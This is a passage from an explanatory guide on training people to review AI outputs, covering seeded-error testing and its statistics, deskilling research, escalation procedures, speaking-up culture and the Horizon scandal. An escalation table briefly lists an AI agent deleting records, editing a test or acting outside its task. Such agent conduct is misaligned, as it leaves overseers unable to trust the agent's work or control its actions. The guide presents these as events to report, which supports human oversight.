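Airport security has used this method for more than two decades under the name threat image projection. While a screener examines X-ray images of passengers' bags, software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into one of them. A message then tells the screener that the threat was artificial if they flagged the bag, or that they missed it if they didn't. Screeners see threats much more often than they otherwise would, and the airport gets a record of how many each person catches.

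Some evidence suggests that the same approach could help people who review AI outputs. In the blood-cell experiment by Epping and colleagues, feedback on more cancerous cells reduced misses. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues did better after seeing their first results, though practice alone may explain the improvement.

Missing an artificial gun in a baggage scan harms nobody because the gun is not in the bag, but a seeded £14,800 in a cost table is a wrong number until someone removes it. The company should put the seeded errors in a copy of the table or have software restore the correct values before anyone pays a supplier or uses the report. Someone other than the reviewer should keep the list of seeded errors and confirm that all of them are gone.

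A fair test also has to resemble the work. The most suitable errors are ones the system has actually made, in roughly the proportions in which it makes them. A second person should confirm that each is wrong and that the reviewer could find the error with the documents she has. The seeded entries must also look like the rest of the table, because reviewers will soon notice if every altered row has a new timestamp.

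The company should tell reviewers that it uses seeded errors, and why, but not where they are. Secret tests could make reviewers feel that their employer is trying to trap them, and they might then hide uncertainty instead of asking for help. Feedback should come soon after the review and cover both the errors the reviewer missed and the correct entries she flagged. If she hears only about misses, the easiest way to improve her record is to flag everything doubtful.

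The number of seeded errors matters too. If the trainer alters ten correct rows a week, the error rate in the invoice table rises from 2% to 3%, which hardly changes the work. A practice table in which half the rows are wrong trains employees faster, but they may then expect the same error rate in real tables and flag far too many correct rows.

### What 28 out of 40 means

After four weeks, the employee has seen 40 seeded errors and caught 28, which gives a hit rate of 70%. She might have caught a few more or fewer with a different 40, so the figure needs a margin of error. The usual approximation for a 95% margin is:

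1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/40) ≈ 0.14

Her true hit rate could plausibly be between 56% and 84%. Narrowing that range to seven points either side would take 160 errors, four times as many.

Small differences between reviewers are therefore weak evidence of a difference in skill. If one reviewer catches 28 of 40 seeded errors and another catches 24, the gap is ten percentage points, but the margin of error on that gap is about 21 points. A manager who awarded a bonus on this basis would largely be rewarding luck. Comparisons before and after training have the same problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 80%, a company needs about 290 seeded errors in each period. It can reach that number by combining several reviewers' results, which is enough to evaluate the training but not each reviewer.

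The overall hit rate can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose 30 of the 40 errors were misread digits, of which she caught 27 (90%), and ten were wrong cost categories, of which she caught one (10%). If the system's real errors are split evenly between the two types, she will catch about 50% of them, not 70%. The workers who checked emissions figures for Beck and colleagues showed a similar contrast between easy and hard errors.

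A hit rate also has to be read together with a false alarm rate. If she flags 5% of correct entries, her sensitivity is about 2.17. Suppose that after a course she catches 34 of 40 seeded errors (85%) but flags 15% of correct entries. Her sensitivity is then about 2.07, so she flags entries more readily but is no better at telling wrong ones from correct ones. This may still be worthwhile if missed errors are very expensive, but the company could have got the same result by asking her to flag more entries.

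Seeded errors can also be used to estimate how many real errors remain. If she finds 14 real errors in a week and her hit rate is 70%, the table probably contained about 14/0.7 = 20, so she missed about six. With a hit rate of 56% she would have missed about 11, and with 84% about three. These estimates hold only if the seeded errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. If they are easier to find, she is missing more than estimated.

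### A training sequence

The following sequence for a new invoice reviewer combines these elements. "Tested" means an experiment compared people with and without this kind of training.

| Step | What the employee does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Work without AI | She enters 50 invoices by hand and compares them with the right answers | Inferred. The Berlin students learned to find faults by hand first, but no group skipped this step |
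| 2. Learn how often and how the system fails | She reads that about 20 of 1,000 entries are wrong and studies real examples of each kind | Tested, with mixed results for warnings and little evidence on lists of failures |
| 3. Experience each kind of failure | She uses the system on practice invoices while it misreads amounts, leaves out invoices and chooses wrong categories | Tested in simulations with students. The benefit did not carry over to other kinds of failure |
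| 4. Check new tables with feedback | She reviews several tables and learns what she missed and what she wrongly flagged | Partly tested. Programmers improved, but practice alone may explain it |
| 5. Continue with seeded errors in real work | She receives about ten a week, with prompt feedback | Inferred from airport screening and the blood-cell experiment |
| 6. Repeat steps 2 and 3 when the system changes | She studies and practises with the new version's errors | Inferred from how specific the benefit of step 3 was |

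The sequence omits a general course on AI. Such a course may help people write better instructions, but there is little evidence that it helps them find errors. The third step deserves the most time because it has the largest measured effect. The employee also needs speaking-up training to practise reporting what she finds.

Nobody has tested the whole sequence, but a company with ten reviewers could do so cheaply. It could randomly choose five to train immediately and five to train a month later, and give all ten the same seeded errors during that month. If each reviewer received 15 seeded errors a week, each group would review 300 in four weeks. That is barely enough to detect a ten-point improvement, and the company would need more if some reviewers are much better than others. A smaller company could still use the sequence, but it probably couldn't tell from its own figures whether the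 training worked.

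## Keeping the expertise that checking depends on

All of this training depends on someone in the company still knowing what a correct entry looks like. Experienced staff may lose skills they no longer use, which researchers call deskilling. Newcomers may never acquire those skills, because an AI system now does the junior work from which their seniors learned. A rusty accountant can probably recover with some practice, but a graduate who has only ever approved AI-written accounts would have to learn the skills for the first time.

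### When experienced staff stop practising

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then used it only on certain dates, so doctors still did some examinations unaided. The researchers compared unaided examinations from about three months before the change with those from the three months after it.

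The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age, sex and reason for referral.

Lost skill is only one possible cause. The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and in January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Consistent with that explanation, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also below the old rate, although the difference was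 not significant after adjustment. In unaided examinations, doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. The researchers had no record of how long each inspection took, so they could not tell whether doctors had become worse at seeing adenomas or just less careful without the AI.

In a review from October 2026, Sánchez found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in this study. A Norwegian trial had more reassuring results. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5%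 with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no better than their first. Using AI apparently had no lasting effect on the doctors' skill, good or bad.

This does not refute the Polish result. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the doctors in their own study had stopped using it, so the loss may be real but temporary. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection, and an editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors may also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide some loss.

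Aviation regulators have worried about deskilling for longer. In 2013 the US regulator, the FAA, warned that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly when something goes wrong. It advised airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand when their workload is low. A second FAA alert, *SAFO 17007* (2017), recommends that pilots periodically fly an entire departure and arrival by hand, and possibly a whole flight. Werfelman (2017) explains that crews should judge for themselves when conditions are suitable, considering factors such as weather, traffic and their own experience.

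According to EASA, the European regulator, some airline operators required full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. ICAO's *Manual Flight Operations*, a safety advisory for the Americas, cites an industry survey in which a significant number of pilots reported that their manual skills had degraded. The American advice is only a recommendation, and the FAA later drew up a survey, *SAFO Survey for Training*, to find out what operators had done about it. Aviation is therefore a sensible precedent for scheduled practice, but it does not prove that such practice prevents accidents.

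Another difference is that pilots may need their old skill to take over within seconds, like the plant operators Bainbridge described, while the invoice employee mostly needs hers to recognise a wrong entry. The ability to recognise errors may fade more slowly than the ability to take control, or she may keep it up by reviewing entries.

### When newcomers never learn

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and could all search the web. A randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

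The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did the work. The gap is nearer to 15 percentage points when calculated from the point scores in the paper. The group with AI finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, where participants had to work out why a piece of code was wrong. These were also the questions most like checking an AI's work. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding Trio itself, such as calling a function without the instruction that makes the program wait for it. People who had to fix such mistakes themselves probably learned how the library works.

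Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants with AI by how they had used it.

| Use of the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
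| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or confirm the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the stronger programmers may have asked better questions. The last row is still worth a manager's attention because the four people in it worked hard, took the longest and learned the least. Participants who retyped the AI's code by hand scored no better on the quiz than those who pasted it.

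More than half the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, so the experiment is about learning a new tool rather than entering a profession. It lasted about an hour, and the quiz followed immediately. The assistant was a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chatbot does, because agents leave people even less to do.

A much larger experiment with schoolchildren shows that the design of the AI matters. For *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues worked with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some had a GPT-4 tutor that would give the answer if asked, and others had a version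 that gave hints and asked pupils to show their own work.

Pupils with the answer-giving tutor scored 48% higher in practice than those with books, but 17% lower in the exam (about 27% instead of 32%). Pupils with the hints-only tutor scored 127% higher than the book group in practice and about the same in the exam.

The answer-giving tutor's mistakes do not seem to explain the harm. It was right only about half the time, but pupils did no worse in the exam on the kinds of problem where its reasoning tended to be wrong. Most had simply asked for answers and apparently copied them without thinking. A more accurate model would therefore have raised their practice scores without necessarily teaching them more. They also did not realise they had learned less than the others.

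The researchers also gave the hints-only tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, so the experiment cannot show how much of the protection came from withholding answers and how much from better feedback.

Newcomers who learn from an AI system may also learn its mistakes. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) gave 86 medical students the tissue-sorting task that Vicente and Matute later used to test warnings. Half the students received suggestions from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one kind of image. They made errors on 35% of those images, compared with 1% for students working alone. After the researchers switched the AI off, the students who had used it still made errors on 26% of such images, compared with 1% for the other students.

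The mistake also spread to new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. On these, 76% of the former users' answers matched the AI's old bias, compared with 39% in the other group. On the remaining images, the former users were slightly more accurate than the other group, so they had picked up good habits as well as a bad one.

The result is striking because the students knew the correct rule before they started. However, the researchers tested them straight afterwards and never told them which answers were wrong, whereas a supervisor might have. Suppose the AI system in the invoice process always books roof repairs as investments. A newcomer who learns the cost categories by reading its tables will think this is correct and will approve the same error in the next table.

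Senior colleagues could correct such misunderstandings if they heard about them. But in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a qualitative study of junior software developers, 12 of 13 accounts describe basic questions to seniors disappearing because AI answers them, while questions about business rules and the overall design remain. Having fewer questions to answer saves seniors time, but they often discover what a junior has misunderstood through basic questions.

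### Ways to keep people in practice

The simplest remedy is to schedule some work without AI. Each month, software could pick 40 invoices at random, since the employee might choose easy ones herself. She would enter the amounts and cost categories before seeing the AI's version. A colleague would then compare both versions with the original invoices and tell her what she got wrong. She should also do a first round before the company introduces the AI, so that it can tell whether her scores later decline.

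Regulators recommend that pilots practise working without automation. In the Polish study, however, doctors' unaided results got worse after AI was introduced, even though they still did 648 of 1,382 examinations without it. If deskilling was the cause, working unaided nearly half the time did not prevent it. Quick feedback on each unaided case might make the practice more effective, but none of these studies tested that.

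For newcomers, attempting a case before seeing the AI's answer is more promising. A trainee would go through four steps:

1. Write down an answer and the reason for it.
2. Look at the AI's answer.
3. If the two differ, open the source document or ask a senior, without assuming that the AI is right.
4. Explain which answer was wrong and why.

The third step is meant to stop the trainee from learning the AI's errors. Outcomes in the Turkish experiment support this approach indirectly, because the tutor that asked pupils for their own work first avoided the harm that the other tutor caused. It did not improve their exam results, but other teaching systems have done better. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a university physics course in which students learned more from a research-designed AI tutor than from active learning in class, and *Instructor-designed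 AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a much broader trial. An employer could configure its own assistant to give trainees hints in the same way.

Simulations, such as those in Deloitte's redesigned training for graduate auditors, can replace some of the junior work that AI has taken over. A trainer could plant errors in last year's accounts and have trainees work from the original documents to a conclusion, first by hand and then with an AI system that makes mistakes. In a week, trainees would see problems that might take a year to come up in real work. In the life-support experiment by Bahner and colleagues, practice with a failing aid greatly reduced missed faults, but the researchers tested students in the same simulator, so it remains unclear whether simulated audits make trainees better at real ones.

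Rotations and supervised review have weaker support. In a rotation, a graduate might spend three months in the purchasing department learning what the company buys and why, then a month entering invoices by hand, before she reviews the AI's table. In supervised review, she checks a batch and writes down her verdicts, a senior checks the same rows without seeing her verdicts, and the two discuss every disagreement. A senior who only countersigned would learn nothing about her reasoning. Both methods resemble traditional apprenticeship and are probably useful, but none of these experiments compared people trained this way with people who were not. Shen and Tamkin list comparing AI help with human help as a question for later research.

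### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Some delivery skills have little value once a machine does the work. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that typing reduced the need for handwriting and that calculators reduced the need for arithmetic. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because remembering exact syntax matters less when an AI can supply it. The invoice employee's typing speed is another such skill.

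Unaided performance may also be the wrong measure. If a colonoscopy centre always uses AI, its patients care about what the doctor and the system find together. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI than they had before it was introduced.

People can also gain skills by directing AI. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do that they could not do before. In the analysis, 36.9% described work previously beyond their reach and 12.4% described new kinds of work, mainly building for AI agents and directing them. Developers also wrote down knowledge they had kept in their heads so that the AI could follow their standards, and a company keeps such notes when an expert leaves. But these are the developers' own accounts, and the Turkish pupils were wrong about how much they had learned.

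The comparison with calculators also has a weakness, because people can rely on a calculator without checking its sums, while an AI system does far more kinds of work and still makes errors without warning. As AI becomes more reliable, companies can safely let more skills go, but the remaining errors will tend to be hard to spot, and a reviewer who no longer has the relevant skill may not recognise them.

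### Deciding which skills to preserve

An employer can begin by listing the skills people used before it adopted the AI. For each one, it should ask which errors would get through if nobody had the skill, how much harm they would do, and whether an independent check could catch them instead. It should also ask whether anyone would have to take over if the AI stopped working.

| Skill | Without it | Other protection | Decision |
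|---|---|---|---|
| Typing amounts quickly | Invoices pile up if the AI system fails | Suppliers can wait a few days | Let it go |
| Reading an unusual invoice | Misread totals get through | The supplier's statement reveals them | Teach it once and refresh it when layouts change |
| Telling a repair from an investment | The same wrong category appears every month | Totals and statements still look right | Practise it regularly |
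| Judging a forecasting method | Managers approve a budget based on a bad forecast | The error may show only a year later | Keep several people who have built forecasts themselves |

Maintaining the third skill costs money. Suppose three employees each practise for two hours a month at £30 an hour, which costs the employer £180 a month. If practice raises the share of category errors they catch from 40% to 60%, and the process makes ten such errors a month at £100 each, the employer saves £200 a month, barely more than the practice costs. At £1,000 per error, it saves £2,000. The employer can estimate both catch rates with seeded errors.

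Not every employee needs every skill, but the employer has to plan for departures. If learning to judge a forecasting method takes three years and the only two people who can do it will retire in five, their successors must start within two years. They must also start by making their own forecasts, real or simulated, because approving the AI's forecasts might teach them little more than what the AI usually produces.

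## Escalating a suspected AI error

An employee who recognises a wrong entry still has to get someone to act on it. Suppose the invoice employee opens a £5,000 invoice on Thursday morning and notices that the AI process has replaced the supplier's bank account number in the company's records. The supplier may have changed banks, the system may have misread the number, or a fraudster may have sent a forged invoice. She cannot tell which from the documents, and the payment is due to go out at 5 p.m.

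From there, the suspicion has to pass through seven steps:

1. **Notice.** She writes down what looks wrong and when she saw it.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** She saves the invoice, the supplier's record before and after the change, and the agent's log.
3. **Contain the effect.** She puts this payment on hold and lets the others go.
4. **Choose the recipient.** She needs someone who can keep the payment on hold and have the account number confirmed.
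5. **Report.** She sends that person what she knows and asks for a specific decision.
6. **Receive a decision.** The recipient releases the payment, cancels it or asks for more evidence, and gives a reason.
7. **Search for the same error elsewhere.** Someone looks for other suppliers whose details the system has changed.

Re-entering the old number or rerunning the process before reporting an error, as people are often tempted to do, may overwrite the only record of what happened. An AI system may also give a different answer the second time, which would leave a technician with nothing to investigate.

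The finance manager can hold the payment but probably can't find out why the system changed the number, so the technician should get a copy of the report. If the manager chose the system, or earns a bonus for how fast it runs, the employee also needs another person to report to, one with no personal interest in whether the system made an error.

The decision needs someone responsible for it, a deadline and a default. If nobody has replied by 5 p.m., the payment should stay on hold, since otherwise the manager's silence has the same effect as approval. The employee should hear the outcome even if it was a false alarm, so that she can learn which suspicions are worth reporting.

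Once the payment is safe, it is easy to forget the last step, checking other records the error may have affected. If the technician finds that the system has changed six suppliers' bank details since Monday's update, someone has to check all six, including any the company has already paid.

### What a usable report contains

The recipient should be able to decide without first having to interview the employee.

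| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| What looks wrong | The account number differs from the one on the supplier's last 11 invoices |
| Where | Payment 417, supplier record changed on Tuesday at 10:42 |
| Evidence | Invoice, old and new records and agent log, all saved in one folder |
| How likely an error is | Perhaps one chance in 50 |
| Possible harm and deadline | £5,000, probably unrecoverable after 5 p.m. today |
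| What she has already done | Put the payment on hold, changed nothing else |
| Decision requested | Phone the supplier on the number in the contract, then release or cancel the payment by 4 p.m. |

Someone reporting a suspected AI error should separate what they saw from how they explain it. For example, "The number has changed" will still be true if their theory about a forged invoice is wrong.

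Hospitals use a similar format called SBAR, for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. In a systematic review in BMJ Open, Müller and colleagues (2018) found moderate evidence that it improves patient safety, especially during telephone calls.

### How strong a suspicion is enough

Escalation is worthwhile when

p × L > C

where p is the probability of an error, L is the loss that escalating could still avoid, and C is the cost of escalating. Suppose C is £40, mostly for the manager's time, and L is £5,000. Then p only has to exceed 40/5,000, so a suspicion of 0.8% is enough.

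At that threshold, 124 of every 125 escalations are false alarms, but they break even because 125 escalations cost £5,000 and prevent one loss of £5,000. A manager who complains that most reports are false alarms is therefore judging them by the wrong standard. An employee who waits until an error seems more likely than not makes a similar mistake, accepting an expected loss of up to £2,500 to save £40.

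L includes only the loss that can still be avoided. If the money has already gone and the bank can recover £1,000, the threshold rises from 0.8% to 4%. If the same fault would misdirect ten later payments of £5,000, L is £50,000 and the threshold falls to 0.08%. If the manager who receives the reports acts on only one in four valid ones, the expected benefit of each report falls to a quarter and the threshold rises from 0.8% to 3.2%.

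Nobody can reliably tell a 0.8% suspicion from a 2% one. The calculation is still useful because it shows that the employee doesn't need to be sure. She should do any quick check first, such as opening the supplier's earlier invoices, as long as it leaves the manager enough time to act.

### Events that should trigger escalation automatically

For some events, the company should require escalation whatever the employee thinks the probability is.

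| Event | Why her judgement is a poor guide |
|---|---|
| A change to a supplier's bank details | A forged invoice can look entirely ordinary |
| An agent deletes records, edits a test or acts outside its task | She cannot see what else it may have done |
| The third correction of the same kind in a month | Each one seems too small to report |
| Possible injury or a possible breach of the law | Nobody has agreed a price for the loss, and legal deadlines may apply |
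| Someone tells her to approve a result without checking it | The pressure affects the judgement itself |

The third row covers a gap in the formula, which weighs each error separately. If each error costs £30 and a report costs £40, no single error is worth reporting, even when she is certain of it. But one such error a week costs the company £1,560 a year.

Automation bias is another reason to set fixed triggers for escalation, since a reviewer who trusts the system too much will underestimate the probability that its output is wrong. A fixed rule also makes the report less personal, because the reviewer is following a procedure rather than accusing a colleague of buying a bad system.

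Too many triggers would make escalation expensive and less effective. At £40 per invoice, a rule that flags five invoices a week costs £200 a week. A rule that flags every tenth invoice costs £4,000, and the manager will soon approve the alerts without reading them.

### Why people stay silent

The formula includes the company's costs, but the employee also weighs her own. Suppose she would pay £100 to avoid the embarrassment of a false alarm, and £200 to avoid the blame if someone traced a missed error to her. She would then speak up only if she thought the chance of an error was more than one in three, although the company would want to hear from her at 0.8%.

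Employees are commonly afraid to raise concerns at work. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% of them had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. A frequent reason was fear of being seen as negative or as a troublemaker.

Deference can keep people from objecting even when they can see clear evidence of an error. In a 1966 experiment by Hofling and colleagues, an unknown caller who said he was a doctor told nurses to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the box. Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to do so before an observer stopped them. In a similar 1977 experiment by Rank and Jacobson, the nurses knew the drug and could talk to colleagues, and only two of 18 were ready to give it. The experiments differed in too many ways to show which change mattered most, but a reviewer who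 can quickly ask a colleague probably finds it easier to object.

Doubt makes AI errors particularly hard to escalate, because a reviewer can often sense that something is wrong with an output without being able to say what. If her manager expects proof, she may wait until she has it before reporting the problem, and by then an incorrect payment, for example, could already have been sent.

People are also less likely to act when they think others could. Darley and Latané (1968) had students overhear what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% sought help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could hear it. When five people receive the same AI-written report, each may assume someone else has queried the odd figure. Making one person responsible for querying such figures is a simple remedy.

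### Production targets and the nH Predict allegations

NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, managed the care of older patients after they left hospital. Its algorithm, nH Predict, projected how long each patient would need to stay in a nursing home or similar facility. In 2023 Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, alleged that the company had made these projections nearly binding.

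The Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, a summary of STAT's series, alleges that NaviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days and pressed employees to follow the projections almost exactly or face dismissal. The company also told care coordinators to time patients' progress reviews so that discharge could fall on the projected date, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). The reporters relied on internal communications and on interviews with five former employees, patients' relatives, lawyers and outside experts.

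NaviHealth replied that it based coverage decisions on Medicare criteria and the patient's insurance plan, not on the tool. It described the tool as a guide for telling families and carers what help a patient may need. Healthcare Dive reported that when patients' families sued in Minnesota in 2023, UnitedHealth gave the same account and said the case had no merit. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let those about breach of contract continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

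Even when a tool is officially only a guide, staff can be punished for departing from it if they have to meet a target based on its projections. If the average projected stay is 20 days, a 1% margin is about five hours. An overall target leaves some room for exceptions, but a coordinator who lets one patient stay an extra week would need shorter stays from other patients to compensate. Settling the dispute would require evidence of how often staff overrode the projection and what happened to those who did. Accounts from five former employees and some internal messages can show that such pressure existed, but not how widespread it was.

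If the allegations are right, the coordinators had to review each patient but could not safely act on what they found. Gaube and colleagues warn about this kind of responsibility without authority. An employer can check for it by asking what each reviewer can stop without permission, and what happened to the last person who stopped something.

### Psychological safety

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson, an organisational researcher at Harvard, compared medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but they had higher rates of detected errors. She attributed this to nurses in those units being more willing to admit and discuss mistakes. A research assistant who observed the units without knowing their error rates also found the ones with high rates more open. The study covered only eight units and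 can't rule out other explanations, but it is a good reason not to treat a low number of reports as proof of good work.

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson defined psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking. She studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company, using questionnaires, interviews and ratings by people outside the teams. Teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help, seek feedback and talk about errors, and they also performed better. She did not assign teams to conditions, so some teams may have felt safe because they were already doing well.

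A randomised trial provides firmer evidence that a leader's conduct affects whether people speak up. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014) had 55 medical students assist in a simulated operation with a surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged them from speaking up. When the surgeon later made a mistake, 82% of the encouraged students spoke up, compared with 30% of the discouraged students. The trial was a single session with students, so it shows that a superior can quickly silence people or draw them out, but not how long the effect lasts. A finance manager could encourage staff at no cost by telling them before each review that she expects to hear about doubtful entries.

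### Training people to speak up

Aviation has the longest experience with this kind of training. In December 1978 a United Airlines flight ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem, and ten people died. The other crew members had mentioned the fuel but had not made him understand how urgent the situation was. In 1981 United introduced crew resource management, training in which captains practise asking for information and junior crew practise giving it.

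*Team Training in the Skies* (Salas et al., 2001) reviewed 58 studies of crew resource management training. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved more as the trainers wanted, at least in simulators. The review could not establish whether the training made flying safer, partly because accidents are too rare to compare.

In health care, the evidence about behaviour is less consistent. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) reviewed 14 interventions meant to improve psychological safety or speaking up and found mixed results. Many evaluations relied on questionnaires. A nurse who says after a course that she would now challenge a surgeon has reported a change in attitude, but she may still say nothing in the operating theatre.

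Two experiments tested whether training anaesthetists to speak up changed their behaviour. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) put 40 trainees through a simulated case, taught them how to challenge a colleague, and then ran a second case. The trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more skilfully in the second case, but there was no untrained group, so practice may explain part of the gain. Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to attend a short workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. Those who attended it beforehand did not speak up significantly more than those who had yet to attend. In interviews, participants named uncertainty about the problem and respect for the other person's experience among the obstacles. A company that buys a one-hour course on speaking up should therefore expect little from the course alone.

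Pian-Smith and colleagues taught the two-challenge rule, which came from aviation. A pilot who twice challenges the pilot flying and gets no adequate response takes over the controls. Hospitals use a milder version, in which the person raises the concern twice and then goes to someone more senior. In the invoice process, the employee might first tell the manager that the account number has changed and ask whether anyone has confirmed it. If the manager says it is probably fine, the employee repeats the concern and adds that the £5,000 may be unrecoverable. If the answer is the same, she keeps the payment on hold and contacts the finance director.

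The rule spares her from deciding, during an awkward conversation, whether to persist. It works only if the manager has agreed to it beforehand and she can keep the payment on hold.

### Stop authority

Stop authority is a worker's recognised right to halt a process without permission. The best-known example is the cord above the assembly line at Toyota plants. A worker who sees a problem pulls it, and a team leader comes to help. The line stops only if they have not solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that work section. Most pulls therefore cause little disruption, which makes it easier to pull the cord over a small doubt.

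An AI-driven process can have the same two stages. When the employee marks a payment as doubtful, the software alerts the manager immediately but keeps preparing the payment run. At 5 p.m. it sends everything except the payments still in doubt. If she suspects the whole table is wrong, perhaps because an update has changed how the system reads account numbers, she should be able to halt the entire run.

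Toyota introduced the cord together with training, nearby team leaders and a habit of looking for causes, so its record cannot show how much the cord alone contributed. Workers would presumably not pull it at a company where doing so angered their supervisor. The EU's AI Act also requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that an overseer can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. Because that requirement concerns the system's design, the employer still has to make it safe for someone to press the button.

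### Near misses

When the employee catches a wrong account number before the payment goes out, the company has had a near miss. She could correct it in ten seconds and tell nobody, but then the next reviewer would have to catch the same error without warning.

The American aviation industry learned this in 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a hill on its approach to Washington Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same hill. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

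Two years later the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. The FAA, which can punish them, generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. People have filed more than a million reports.

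A company can copy the main features on a small scale. The form should take two minutes, and someone outside the employee's chain of command should read it. The company should publish the changes it makes in response to reports and promise not to punish honest mistakes. Confidential reports are more useful than anonymous ones because whoever reads them can ask the employee questions. But in a team of three, removing a name may not hide who wrote the report.

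The number of reports isn't an error rate, because a rise from three to 12 a month may mean that the system has got worse or that staff have become more willing to report, as in Edmondson's hospital units. To help separate the two, a trainer could occasionally plant an error that calls for escalation and record whether the employee reports it and how long the decision takes.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

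Horizon was conventional accounting software, not AI, but it is a clear modern case of an organisation rejecting correct reports of computer errors. The British Post Office introduced it in 1999 to record sales and cash in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster (the self-employed person who ran the branch) liable. About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The public inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of the scandal.

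Many subpostmasters noticed that something was wrong and reported it to the Post Office's helpline, but the process failed after that. The Post Office also demanded the missing money and conducted many of the prosecutions itself, so it had a strong interest in the software being right. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, held the detailed transaction data and a log of known errors, while subpostmasters could see only their own branch's figures. Horizon had no function for disputing a shortfall. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and subpostmasters had no access to that evidence.

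There was also no effective search for the same error elsewhere. Many subpostmasters recalled the helpline telling them that nobody else had such problems. Suppose that one branch in 1,000 normally has an unexplained shortfall each year, or about ten cases in a network of 10,000 branches. If 60 appear in the year after new software arrives, the software is an obvious suspect, but investigators who examine each case separately will miss the increase and see only 60 possible thefts.

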